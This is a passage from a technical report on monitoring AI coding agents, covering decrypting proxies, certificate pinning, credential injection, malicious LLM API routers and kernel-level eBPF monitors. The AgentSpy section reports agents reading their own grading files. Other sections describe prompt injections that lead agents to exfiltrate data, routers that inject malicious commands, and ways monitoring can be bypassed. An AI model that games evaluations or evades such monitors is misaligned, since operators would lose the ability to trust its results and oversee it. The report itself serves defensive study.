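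| Gemini CLI and other Node.js programs | The list shipped with Node.js | A setting that adds the system's store or its root |
| A program that pins | Only chains containing a pinned key | An exception by the developer |

Once an operator has installed its root in the system's store, it keeps its visibility into programs that rely on that store. A program with its own list of trusted authorities usually fails to connect until someone changes a setting. Cisco describes a case where the Claude Code extension for a popular code editor rejected an inspecting proxy even though the proxy's root was already in the system's store. Pointing Node.js directly to the root fixed the problem. Such failures take up the operator's time, and the operator also loses visibility if a hurried administrator responds by exempting the destination from inspection.

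Anthropic warns that a certificate setting made only in a terminal may not reach Claude Code's background agents, because they run under a separate process that may have started elsewhere, and it recommends central settings instead. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the hosting environment manages the connection to the model, and Claude Code ignores an extra certificate named in a settings file. A company that wants its own proxy on that connection has more control if it runs the agent on its own machines.

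Besides the main program, the container runs package managers, scripts and command-line tools that the agent starts, each with its own way of finding trusted authorities. Agents that drive a browser may encounter fewer pins than a person using Chrome, since the Chromium project intends its built-in list of pins for Chrome and asks the makers of other browsers to get each site's agreement before using it.

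Pinning appears to be uncommon. OpenFirma's *Enable HTTPS MITM*, a guide to a proxy that runs beside an agent, says that most software development kits for language models and most online business services do not pin, though those for banking and security sometimes do. On phones, *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (2020) examined 1.3 million apps and found pins in 0.67 per cent of those with custom network settings. Apps can also pin in their own code, so the true share may be higher.

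### When a program pins

OpenFirma tells operators to respect a pin and not tamper with it. That leaves three choices.

The operator can exempt the destination from decryption, but it will then see less. OpenFirma's log shows the host, the path and the kind of action for an inspected request to OpenAI's service, but only the host for an exempted one. This may be enough for a bank's payment service, which keeps its own records of each transaction and is poorly suited to hiding a customer database. Exempting the code-hosting site is a bad choice because anyone can open an account there and upload files.

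The operator can also replace the program with one that does not pin certificates. This is often the easiest option because most services can be reached through more than one software development kit, but it takes some engineering work, and the replacement may be less well maintained.

The last option is to refuse the connection. OpenFirma lets an operator list destinations where a failed inspection blocks the request. For other inspected destinations, the proxy falls back to checking only the host when inspection fails. That fallback keeps work moving, but the choice of software can then determine how much the operator sees. When an untrusted agent chooses and installs some of its own tools, refusal is the safer default for any destination that accepts uploads, with exemptions granted one at a time.

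### The hostile intermediary

An operator benefits from pinning too. Its agent sends source code and passwords over the network all day, and a fraudulent certificate like those issued through DigiNotar could expose them. Giving up a pin removes one defence against that, although Certificate Transparency now provides some of the same protection.

A certificate pin only confirms which site the data are going to, so it would still match if an agent uploaded the customer database to a stranger's account on a pinned code-hosting site. An operator that distrusts both the network and the agent needs to authenticate the destination and read the request. A decrypting proxy can do both if it checks the site's certificate as carefully as the agent's program would have.

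The larger drawback is that the company must now guard its own certificate authority. Anyone who steals its private key can impersonate any unpinned site to every program that trusts the authority. OpenFirma calls this authority the most security-sensitive part of its system and tells operators to make only the agent's process trust it, never the whole machine. Some operators go further and create an authority for a single sandbox. With either approach, the people who use the same machine keep their ordinary protection.

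It also matters who else can add an authority. okTurtles (2015) complained that Dell had installed a root certificate on its computers that no user had asked for, and that this certificate could override pins in Chrome. A code repository is another possible route, because it can contain settings for the agent that opens it, and a stranger may have written them. When the Claude desktop app manages the connection to the model, Claude Code ignores proxy and certificate settings from a repository and accepts them only from the user's or administrator's settings.

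## Proxies that decrypt an agent's traffic

The agent's TLS connection ends at a decrypting proxy, which reads the request and opens a second connection to the destination. Companies have long used such proxies to catch incoming malware and outgoing confidential files. An agent is easier to put behind one than an employee's laptop, because the operator builds the agent's sandbox, routes its traffic and chooses which certificate authorities its programs accept.

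### From the sandbox to the site

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for operators of Claude Code and related agents, tells them to run the proxy outside the agent's container, add the proxy's root certificate to the container's trust store and direct the container's traffic to the proxy. If the software company had done this, its agent's 3:10 a.m. transfer would have gone as follows:

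1. A program in the container tries to reach the code-hosting site. The container has no network connection of its own, only a local channel to a proxy on the host machine, so the program has to go through the proxy.
2. The proxy makes a certificate in the site's name and signs it with the company's own authority. The program finds that authority in its trust store and accepts the proxy as the site.
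3. The program encrypts its request and sends it. The proxy has the keys to this connection and decrypts the request.
4. The proxy compares the request with the company's rules, records it, and either refuses it or lets it through.
5. If it lets the request through, the proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real site, checks the site's certificate and forwards the request. The response comes back the same way, so the proxy can read that too.

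The next morning, the security team could look up what data was sent and which account received it, if the proxy had logged both.

The container's lack of any other network connection matters as much as the decryption. Most command-line tools follow a setting that sends their traffic through a proxy, but Anthropic points out that some don't, including a common Node.js function in its default configuration. Such a program would accidentally bypass the proxy if the container had another way out. Because it doesn't, the program fails and somebody notices. An operator who needs the program to work can redirect its traffic at the network level to a transparent proxy, which requires no proxy settings in the program. The guide describes equivalent restrictions for other sandboxes, such as a virtual machine without an external network interface or a private cloud network whose firewall blocks everything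 except the proxy.

An allowlist can't check the contents of requests to the model, but Claude Code has a setting that sends these requests to an address the operator chooses. A proxy at that address receives them unencrypted and can read them before forwarding them to Anthropic over TLS, without a special certificate. The setting covers only model requests, so uploads to the code-hosting site still pass through an encrypted tunnel unless the operator decrypts those too.

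### Keys the agent never holds

A coding agent needs credentials, such as the token that lets it push changes to the company's repository. Operators usually put these in a file or setting inside the sandbox. Cloudflare, which also rents out sandboxes for agents, considers this the simplest method and the least secure. Malicious instructions in a web page might cause the agent to send the token to an attacker, or the agent might include it in a bug report by mistake.

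A proxy that decrypts requests can also change them. The agent sends a request without a token, and the proxy adds one before forwarding the request to the site. The agent can therefore use the repository without holding a token it could leak. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) explains how the proxy can choose a different credential for each sandbox. An operator can also replace a credential without changing the sandbox.

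Credential injection works with most outside services only if the proxy decrypts the traffic, because the proxy must put the token inside the encrypted request. Operators therefore have a reason to decrypt even if they have little interest in monitoring. As a side effect of protecting a credential, a company may gain the ability to read everything its agents send.

An operator can protect credentials without intercepting traffic by giving the agent a tool that passes its commands to a service outside the sandbox. That service then makes the authenticated request itself. Anthropic's example is a tool for git, the version-control system, that forwards commands to a proxy on the host. The service can log each command it receives, which gives the operator a record the agent did not write. But someone has to build or install a tool for every service the agent uses, and the record covers only what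 the agent does through those tools.

Hiding a key from the agent does not reduce what the agent can do with it. If the company's token can write to every repository, an agent whose requests carry that token can too, and Anthropic warns operators about permissive credentials for permitted sites. An allowlist that permits a code-hosting site does not distinguish the company's account there from a stranger's, but credential injection by the proxy can help. If the proxy replaces any credential in a request with the company's own, an upload meant for a stranger's account should either fail or end up somewhere the company can find it. This depends on the proxy recognising every form of credential the site accepts, which an operator would have to check for each site.

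### What Anthropic's and Cloudflare's proxies record

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a lightweight sandbox that runs without containers, has a built-in proxy. By default, the proxy checks the requested site's name against an allowlist and does not decrypt traffic. The program inside the sandbox supplies that name, so Anthropic warns that code there may be able to reach hosts not on the list. It recommends a decrypting proxy for operators whose threat model requires stronger guarantees, and leaves them to choose and run one.

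This is a reasonable default for a developer working alone on a laptop, who would otherwise have to manage a certificate authority to monitor an agent they are already watching. It is a poor fit for the software company, whose agent works overnight near a customer database. Anthropic draws a similar contrast between a developer's laptop and a company that processes customer data on a system many customers share.

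In April 2026, Cloudflare announced a design that includes a decrypting proxy. The operator writes a short program, called an outbound Worker, that receives the sandbox's web requests. It runs on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. To read encrypted requests, Cloudflare creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox. It puts the authority's certificate into the sandbox, where programs trust it by default, and keeps the private key in a helper process outside. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) states that the key never leaves that process and that no two instances share a key. Cloudflare's ordinary containers don't trust the authority unless configured to.

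The operator can also change the rules while the sandbox is running. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the sandbox can contact GitHub and a package registry while it downloads what it needs, and then loses all web access. If the agent later read a file containing malicious instructions, it couldn't send any data out over the web.

| Arrangement | What the proxy can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
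| Anthropic's sandbox runtime, default settings | The site's name, as the program gives it | The account, the path and the content |
| Claude Code's model requests sent to the operator's proxy | Everything the agent sends to the model and receives back | Encrypted requests to other services |
| Anthropic's design with a decrypting proxy | Web requests and responses in full | Requests from programs that reject the proxy's certificate; activity inside the sandbox |
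| Cloudflare's sandbox with interception on | Web requests and responses in full | Requests from programs that reject the proxy's certificate; activity inside the sandbox |

A proxy doesn't necessarily log everything it can read. Anthropic advises operators to log all traffic at the proxy, but what goes into the log depends on the proxy they pick. Cloudflare shows outbound requests in a dashboard and lets the operator's program log more. Its simplest example blocks every request that isn't a GET, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and logs the method and address of each blocked request. That program would have stopped an ordinary upload at 3:10 a.m., and the security team would have seen where the agent tried to send it but not what it contained, because the example doesn't record request bodies.

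None of these proxies can show which files the agent opened or which commands it ran, unless a request contains some trace of them. An operator has to collect that information on the machine itself.

Cloudflare's customers also have to trust Cloudflare, which decrypts their traffic on its own machines. An operator that runs a proxy on its own hardware keeps the decrypted data to itself but has to maintain the proxy, which even companies that sell such products have often done badly.

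### The record of interception products

Most of the evidence comes from people's browsers. In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) worked out how a server can detect interception. Each browser offers a characteristic list of encryption methods, in a characteristic order, when it opens a TLS connection. It also identifies itself in its web requests. If a request identifies the browser as Chrome but the connection doesn't look like one of Chrome's, something between the browser and the server probably opened it.

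They applied this to 7.75 billion connections, collected between August 2015 and May 2016 at Mozilla's Firefox update servers, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare. They did not need the browser's name for the update servers, since only certain versions of Firefox connect there. They then graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared it with what the browser would have achieved alone. They called a connection severely broken if an attacker on the network could have intercepted and decrypted it.

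| Where they measured | Share of connections intercepted | Intercepted connections made less secure | Intercepted connections severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, United States only | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |
| Shopping sites, network middleboxes only | not given | 62.3% | 58.1% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to an operator. It covers connections that showed signs of a proxy on the network, usually a company's, and excludes most of the antivirus programs that account for much of the interception elsewhere in the table. More than half of these connections were severely broken, so products that companies had bought to improve their security often weakened it.

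The researchers also tested twelve corporate products at their default settings. Eleven weakened the connection, five of them severely, for instance by failing to check certificates properly or by offering encryption methods that attackers could break. The twelfth copied the browser's list of encryption methods. Interception did improve 14 per cent of the intercepted connections at Cloudflare, where the proxy was more up to date than the browser behind it.

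Those products are a decade old, so the figures shouldn't be read as an estimate for an agent's proxy in 2026. Some of the weaknesses came from old encryption methods that OpenSSL had only just begun to remove. But *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) found hardly better results in thirteen products tested between July 2017 and March 2018, again at their default settings. Four didn't check websites' certificates at all, so anyone who could impersonate a site to the appliance could impersonate it to everyone behind the appliance. Three came with a ready-made private key instead of generating one for each customer. Nine stored their private keys unencrypted, and on seven of those, unprivileged programs could read the key.

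More recently, Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone (2024), in *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors*, ran 49 tests with faulty or unusual certificates on two antivirus products and two proxies that operators use for agents, mitmproxy and Squid. Anthropic's guide names both proxies as options. The 2022 versions of both proxies rejected certificates that had false signatures, came from unknown authorities or were not yet valid, an improvement on products that checked nothing.

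But both proxies accepted revoked certificates. An authority revokes a certificate that should no longer be trusted, perhaps because someone has stolen its key. A proxy that ignored revocation would have accepted DigiNotar's fraudulent certificates even after DigiNotar revoked them, until someone removed DigiNotar from the proxy's list of authorities. One of the two antivirus products blocked revoked certificates in most of the tests, so the check was feasible.

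*Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) describes an overwhelming consensus among researchers that interception weakens connections, and proposes passive decryption with the session keys instead. The program keeps its own connection to the site and checks the certificate itself, so a proxy's poor certificate checking cannot weaken the connection. But a tool that only reads copies of the traffic cannot add a credential to a request, and it may not recognise a customer database until after the data has been sent.

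### Official guidance

Government agencies have generally treated interception as a legitimate measure that an organisation needs a good reason to adopt. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert issued in March 2017 by the response team of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, after the Durumeric study, warns that a program behind a proxy can verify only its connection to the proxy. The program cannot independently check the connection from the proxy to the site, which may use weak encryption even when the program's own connection uses strong encryption.

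The alert recommends that organisations test the product before relying on it. A public test site offers connections with deliberately faulty certificates. If a fault would stop a program that connects directly, it should also stop one behind the proxy. The test takes little effort, and an agent's operator could run it automatically with every rebuild of the sandbox.

In November 2019 the US National Security Agency published an advisory on managing the risks of TLS inspection, and CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) urged administrators to review and apply it. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's *Factsheet TLS interception*, which the centre no longer maintains, similarly advised organisations to weigh the added risks and meet several preconditions before intercepting TLS traffic. This guidance predates coding agents, but the advice about checking certificates applies to them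 with little change.

### Intermediaries that strangers run

Many agents already send all their model requests through an LLM API router, which can read them without anyone having to install a certificate. The router accepts requests for many providers' models at a single address, picks a provider, and passes the answer back. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using one: managing keys, reducing costs, and switching to another model when the first is unavailable. The developer enters the router's address in the agent's settings, so the router is the intended destination of the agent's TLS connection. It decrypts each request and opens a new connection to the provider.

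The router can also change the provider's response, including the commands that the agent's runtime will carry out. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that an altered command runs with the developer's authority, and that the agent cannot tell whether the router changed the response.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this goes wrong. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes the procedure in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, executed every command that came back, and watched for suspicious effects. They also exposed bait credentials to the routers to detect any later use.

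One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the agent's instructions. Two of the nine did so only under particular conditions, so a short trial would have missed them. Seventeen of the free routers, about 4 per cent, led to someone using a bait credential for Amazon's cloud service, and one led to the theft of a small amount of cryptocurrency.

The researchers then set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's traffic began to pass through them. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. The users had probably never heard of the decoys, since a user chooses only the first router, which may pass requests to another.

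The sample came from the cheap end of the market, mostly Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and left out routers that companies run for their own staff. It is therefore weak evidence of how often a company's own proxy misbehaves, but better evidence of what someone who controls a router can do. The proxy that the software company would install would read everything its agent sends and could change anything the agent receives, and an intruder who took it over could do the same.

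Liu and colleagues tested some defences that need no help from the provider. According to Crosley, the most effective one blocked commands that downloaded from unapproved sites or installed unapproved packages. In an artificial test, it stopped every malicious sample and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless commands, but it stopped none of the samples designed to evade it. The researchers would prefer providers to sign their models' responses so that the agent's runtime could detect any changes to them. They found no major provider that did so.

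Signed responses would suit operators because a monitoring proxy needs to read the model's answers but seldom needs to alter them, and credential injection changes only requests. An operator could keep monitoring traffic through the proxy without having to trust it not to tamper with the answers. Signatures would not protect secrets in the requests, which the proxy reads before the provider receives them.

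### Harms that a single-sandbox authority removes

Using a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, and only for as long as the sandbox exists, avoids several of the older problems. Someone who stole the key to one of Cloudflare's sandboxes could deceive only the programs in that sandbox, and would still need to intercept their connection to the site. The key to a company-wide authority would let a thief deceive programs outside the sandbox too. Generating a new key for every instance also rules out the ready-made keys that Waked and colleagues found.

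Old root certificates are also less of a worry in a sandbox, because its trust store is normally deleted along with it. Berbecaru and colleagues note that an interception product's root certificate can be valid for around ten years and stays in the trust store after the product stops working, for example because its licence has expired.

The short-lived certificate authority does not affect the connection between the proxy and the site. A proxy that accepts revoked certificates will do so however carefully it guards its own key, and the agent still cannot check the site's certificate. This is a reason to run the certificate tests on the proxy's outgoing side, where nearly all the failures in the studies occurred.

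It also does not make the proxy a safer place to keep secrets. Injection moves credentials out of many sandboxes and into one system, which becomes more attractive to attackers as the number of agents grows. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source router that companies can host themselves and that Anthropic's guide also lists. The flaw, fixed in August 2026, let any authenticated user make the proxy send its stored provider credentials to a destination of the user's choice. An agent with an ordinary key to the proxy is an authenticated user, so in affected versions the proxy's incomplete checks on incoming requests left those credentials exposed to the agent.

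The operator can limit the damage by restricting what the proxy's credentials can do and how long they last. A token that can write to one repository for an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that can write to all of them indefinitely. Cloudflare discusses a scheme in which a workload exchanges proof of its identity for a very short-lived token, but many services don't support it. For those services, the operator can at least give each agent its own token and replace the tokens often. The operator can also keep the credentials in a different process from the one that parses the agent's requests, though this makes the system more complicated.

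The proxy's log is another store of secrets. A complete log of the software company's traffic would contain source code, and if the 3:10 a.m. transfer was the customer database, the log would hold a second copy of it. Crosley advises people who send their traffic through someone else's router to remove secrets from their own logs and keep those logs where the router cannot reach them. The same precautions make sense for an operator's proxy. One compromise would be to record the destination, size and a hash of every request but keep the full content only of requests that break a rule. The team might then lack the content of a transfer that had looked harmless.

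An operator that owns the machine may not need to intercept the agent's traffic. Durumeric and colleagues urged antivirus makers to reconsider interception because antivirus software already runs on the user's computer, where it can reach the files and the browser's memory. The owner of a sandbox's host has similar access, and reading the data there would let the agent's programs check websites' certificates themselves. The operator would still need a proxy or a tool outside the sandbox to keep credentials away from the agent.

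## Process memory and monitoring from the operating system

An operator can see an agent's requests without intercepting its TLS connection by reading them in the agent's memory before they are encrypted. But operating systems restrict who can read a running program's memory, because it often also holds passwords, keys and private messages.

### What memory isolation protects

Linux traditionally let any program examine the memory of the same user's other programs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page describes the danger. An attacker who broke into someone's chat program could go on to extract credentials from their browser or remote-login sessions, without having to trick them into typing a password. Yama, an optional part of the kernel, offers four settings:

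| Setting | Who can attach to a running program and examine it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Most programs of the same user, and administrators |
| 1 | The program that started it, any program it has nominated, and administrators |
| 2 | Administrators only |
| 3 | Nobody |

Ubuntu's *Process and memory protections* dates the restriction in setting 1 to Ubuntu 10.10, released in 2010. The restriction also protects people from agents. If a coding agent runs under an engineer's account on her laptop, the agent's programs can't attach to her browser and read her passwords. An operator who changed the setting to 0 to watch the agent would remove that protection and gain nothing, because an administrator can already attach under setting 1.

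On Windows, some of the most sensitive memory belongs to LSASS, the process that checks sign-ins. Microsoft's *Detecting and preventing LSASS credential dumping attacks* (2022) says LSASS can hold the credentials of the current user and of a domain administrator, who manages a whole company's network. New installations of Windows 11 on suitable company machines therefore run LSASS as a protected process, whose memory other programs can't read. Microsoft's *Configuring additional LSA protection* warns that there is generally no supported way to debug a protected process while it is running.

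On a Mac, the kernel blocks every attempt to attach to a protected system process, even by an administrator, according to Apple's *Runtime Protections* (2015). Developers outside Apple can use the Hardened Runtime, which guards an app against code injection and memory tampering. Apple requires it for notarisation, its malware check for apps distributed outside its store, according to Apple's *Hardened Runtime*. Chromium tells developers who want to debug a released copy of Chrome on a Mac to relax a system-wide protection or re-sign the app.

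### Administrators and the kernel

Some of these defaults protect a program only from other programs, some also protect it from the machine's administrator, and a few protect it even from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages every program's memory. An agent in a Linux container normally has protection only from other programs. The software company administers the server and chooses its kernel, so memory isolation doesn't stop the company from examining its own agent.

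Protection from the administrator could matter if the company's engineers ran a notarised agent app on their Macs. The company could relax the system-wide protection to attach a debugger, but that would also leave the engineers' other apps less protected. Moving the agent to a Linux server would be simpler.

Protection from the kernel is rarer. Windows Credential Guard keeps some credentials in a separate process that the rest of the operating system can't read. Confidential computing extends this to whole programs, hiding their memory from the machine's owner.

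Linux also has a feature called lockdown that can restrict what an administrator does to the kernel. According to Ubuntu's *Kernel protections*, since version 20.04 lockdown has stopped administrators from loading code that could manipulate the kernel's data on Ubuntu machines that verify their software at start-up. This helps an operator because an agent that gained administrator rights would find it harder to disable monitoring in the kernel.

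Lockdown has a stricter mode that hides secrets in the kernel's memory from administrators. The developer Matthew Garrett explains on his blog, mjg59, that Linux has no strong way to mark which parts of that memory are secret, so the mode has to restrict access broadly. The Linux manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists eBPF and kernel probes, which monitoring tools rely on, among the features that lockdown disables or restricts. An operator who turns on the stricter mode should check that its monitoring still works.

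### Small programs inside the kernel

An operator seldom needs to search an agent's memory. A program has to send the kernel a request, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A monitor in the kernel can detect these requests whether they come from the agent itself or from a script it started.

eBPF lets an administrator put such an observer into the kernel without rewriting the kernel. It began on Linux, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) mentions Windows as another system that can host it. The *eBPF Documentation* describes how it works:

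1. The operator chooses a hook, which is an event that will trigger the observer, such as a system call that opens a file.
2. A privileged process loads a small program for that hook. Ordinary programs can't do this unless an administrator has allowed it.
3. A verifier examines every path through the small program. It rejects the program if it might run forever or use memory outside its bounds.
4. The kernel translates the program into machine code and runs it each time the event occurs. The program stores its observations in a table that ordinary software can read.

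The verifier protects the machine from badly written monitoring programs. It is "not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing", so it will accept a well-written program that spies on people.

A hook can also be a function inside an ordinary program. The operator can attach an observer to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic, and copy each request just before encryption and each response just after decryption. As with passive decryption, the agent's software still checks the site's original certificate itself, so certificate pinning doesn't prevent this. But the operator has to find the right functions in each program, and some programs include their own encryption library.

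Kernel monitoring is also harder for the agent to interfere with than a log in the agent's own software. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which presents a defence called Argus, explains that this is because eBPF programs run in the kernel, isolated from the process they monitor.

### Stated intentions and system actions

System calls provide little evidence of why a program made them. An agent that backs up the customer database and one that steals it may both open the same file and connect to an outside address. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, concludes that kernel monitoring is good at enforcing fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on contacting a certain address, but can't show whether an action fits what the user wanted. Under the specification, vendors may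 not claim compliance on the basis of kernel monitoring alone.

The agent's own log, by contrast, can record that a script ran but not what the script did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between this log and the operating system's record a "semantic gap" and presents a tool that joins the two.

AgentSight uses eBPF to record the agent's decrypted exchanges with its model, along with the file, process and network activity that follows. To link an action to an exchange, it tracks the tree of processes the agent starts, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and checks whether a filename, web address or command in the response reappears in a system call. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything that looks wrong.

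In the security test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and it then sent a file of system account details to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the first visit to the page to the final transfer, and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal and rated an attack as highly likely.

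Only one of the three cases that Zheng and colleagues describe was an attack. The other two were an agent stuck repeating a failed search and a team of six agents delaying one another. They report no count of false alarms on ordinary sessions. An observer model could also make mistakes, particularly if it reads text that an attacker wrote to mislead it.

AgentSight can compare actions only with what the agent and its model write to each other. That works well for prompt injection, because the user's request and the malicious instruction both appear in the exchange. A model that gave a plausible but false reason for opening the database would be harder to catch. Even then, the security team would have a record it lacked at 3:10 a.m., showing which program opened the file and where it then connected.

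Monitoring with AgentSight slowed Claude Code slightly. The agent took 3.4 per cent longer to study a code repository, 4.9 per cent longer (about one second) to write some code and 0.4 per cent longer to compile a repository. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without.

### What passing the tests can hide

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules to what the agent did instead of using a second model. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. In one run, an agent checking a bibliography executed a short piece of code. The agent's log recorded this as one action, but AgentSpy recorded the code connecting 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

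The researchers gave 77 tasks to three models, three times each. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two researchers independently inspected the agent's actions in each of these combinations. In 16 of the 88 (18 per cent), the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run. These included six (7 per cent) in which it read the files used to grade it. In 15 of the 88 (17 per cent), it reached the right answer without the guidance that developers had supplied.

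Some of this is harmless, such as a web search that the task hadn't asked for, made after other lookups had failed. Reading the grading files is more serious because it undermines the test result. All six cases came from one model, so the 7 per cent is weak evidence about agents in general.

AgentSpy also measures how alike two runs are. For each kind of resource (commands, files and hosts), it works out the share *p(r)* of the activity that went to each resource *r*. The similarity of runs *a* and *b* is then

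Σ min(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*ᵦ(*r*)) / Σ max(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*ᵦ(*r*)),

which is 1 if the two runs used the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they had none in common. AgentSpy averages the results for the three kinds. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more alike than a set that included runs of another task. The researchers chose the other task to be as different as possible, so this was a fairly easy test. An operator might still use the measure to pick out an odd run for a person to inspect.

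For the security test, the researchers hid five kinds of attack in the guidance files. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those. AgentSpy raised no alarm in the seven runs where the agent didn't carry out the attack, or in another 25 runs without the malicious instruction. All four attacks it missed were the same kind, a change inside the agent's permitted workspace that would do harm only later. Because the researchers used one example of each kind of attack, it is more accurate to say that AgentSpy caught four attacks out of five than 14 out of 18.

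Bühler and colleagues also measured the slowdown more carefully, running each of twelve tasks ten times with monitoring and ten times without, and found no significant difference. Agents varied so much between runs that the standard deviation ranged from 7 to 85 per cent of the median, and confirming the differences they saw would have taken between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. Three runs are therefore probably too few to tell whether AgentSight slows agents by 1 per cent or 5 per cent, though a large slowdown would have been obvious.

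### Actions that continue after the agent stops

AgentSight follows the agent's process tree and looks for actions within half a second of a response. It can miss the link to the agent when an unrelated program runs a file the agent wrote an hour earlier. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling the file itself.

AgentLoupe numbers each new exchange between the agent and its model. The number passes to the process that acts on the exchange, to any process it starts, and to the files they write and the connections they open. Any program that later opens one of those files also inherits the number. The security team can then trace a suspicious connection back to the exchange that led to it, even if the agent stopped running long before.

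Bao and colleagues staged two cases, and AgentLoupe traced both. In one, a system service ran a malicious script that the agent had written earlier. In the other, the agent wrote an instruction into a file in one session and followed it in a second session. They haven't measured how often the tool attaches a label wrongly or misses one, and they acknowledge that labels could spread too far.

*Agent-Warden*, from Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), tracks files and processes in a similar way but never reads the agent's exchanges with its model. It keeps a set *M* of marked processes and files, which at first contains only the agent. If *u* is in *M* and an event passes influence from *u* to *v*, then *v* is added to *M*. Writing passes influence from a process to a file, reading passes it from a file to a process, and starting a program passes it from parent to child. When a marked child process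 ends, its parent is also marked, even if the parent used nothing the child produced. This makes the system less likely to miss influence that passes through a short-lived process, but it also creates some false links.

Cui and colleagues tested one scenario with a known correct answer. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 30 runs of each of two versions on two types of processor. This shows that it is reliable on the chain it was built to find, but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. Its marks disappear when the machine restarts and may also do so when memory runs short, and it doesn't detect some kinds of file access. It doesn't yet cover network connections, so it would have missed the 3:10 a.m. transfer.

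| Tool | What it records | Main tests | Result | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Exchanges with the model; processes, files and connections | Three staged cases | Flagged the one attack | 0.4–4.9%, three runs |
| AgentSpy | System calls and network traffic | 77 tasks; 50 security runs | Caught 14 of 18 attacks | No significant difference, ten runs |
| AgentLoupe | Exchanges with the model; labels on processes, files and connections | Two staged cases | Traced both | 4.5–8.0%, five runs |
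| Agent-Warden | Processes and files | One preset scenario | Full chain in every run | 0.2–3.5%, 90 rounds |

The running times come from different workloads, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Bao and colleagues did compare AgentLoupe directly with AgentSight, which added 1.7 to 4.5 per cent to the running time on the same tasks. They attribute most of the difference to passing labels along.

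For the software company, AgentSpy has the broadest test results, but its rules would have to identify the customer database as sensitive. AgentSight and AgentLoupe would help the team more in working out why the agent had opened the database.

### If the kernel is not intact

All four tools depend on an intact kernel. Cui and colleagues say they trust the kernel, the eBPF system and the privileged program that loads Agent-Warden, and they assume the agent hasn't gained control of the kernel. Bühler and colleagues assume that the operating system and the agent's own software are benign, and that the attacker has tampered only with the guidance. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries they watch as "tamper-proof", and Bao and colleagues don't state the assumption. None of the four papers reports testing its tool against an agent that was trying to defeat it.

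*ClawLess* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harsher assumption, that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that someone will eventually lure them into doing so. The design checks each system call against a policy and blocks forbidden ones. It can also change the rules as the agent works, for instance by cutting off outgoing connections once the agent has read a sensitive file. But Lu and colleagues assume that their own security software and hardware have no vulnerabilities, and concede that such components don't exist in practice. They report no tests of the design.

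The choice of sandbox affects how much an operator has to trust the kernel. An ordinary container shares the server's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could expose both the server and the monitor. Lu and colleagues put a second, smaller kernel between the agent and the real one. They count one published vulnerability in ten years for this kind of sandbox, against 37 for the container software Docker. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, so an operator who wants to see the agent's system calls usually has to put the monitor inside the virtual machine, as AgentSpy does.

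It therefore makes sense to keep a second record outside the machine. A proxy elsewhere on the network records less, but its log should survive an attack on the sandbox's kernel. If the agent's traffic in the proxy's log doesn't match the connections in the kernel's record, one of the records is wrong.

### Reading everyone on the machine

A monitor with enough privilege to read an agent's session can usually read a person's too. On Linux, a process with permission to load eBPF programs and trace other processes can observe any process on the system and read its memory. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen et al., 2026) describes this as close to "all-or-nothing", because Linux can't confine those permissions to one group of processes. An attacker who took over the monitor on an engineer's laptop could read the passwords and messages that memory isolation would otherwise protect.

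AgentSight filters events in the kernel and passes on only those from the agent and the processes it started. This reduces both intrusion on people and the amount of data, but the filter is part of the monitoring software, so whoever controls that software can change it. The filter also cannot distinguish a person's activity from the agent's when the person uses a program the agent started.

Labels that follow files can also spread beyond the agent's own work. If an engineer opens a report the agent wrote, Agent-Warden's rules mark her text editor and then any file she saves from it. The operator would have to decide when to stop tracking. AgentLoupe helps by letting users exclude chosen items and set labels to expire, but each exclusion could also hide something the agent did.

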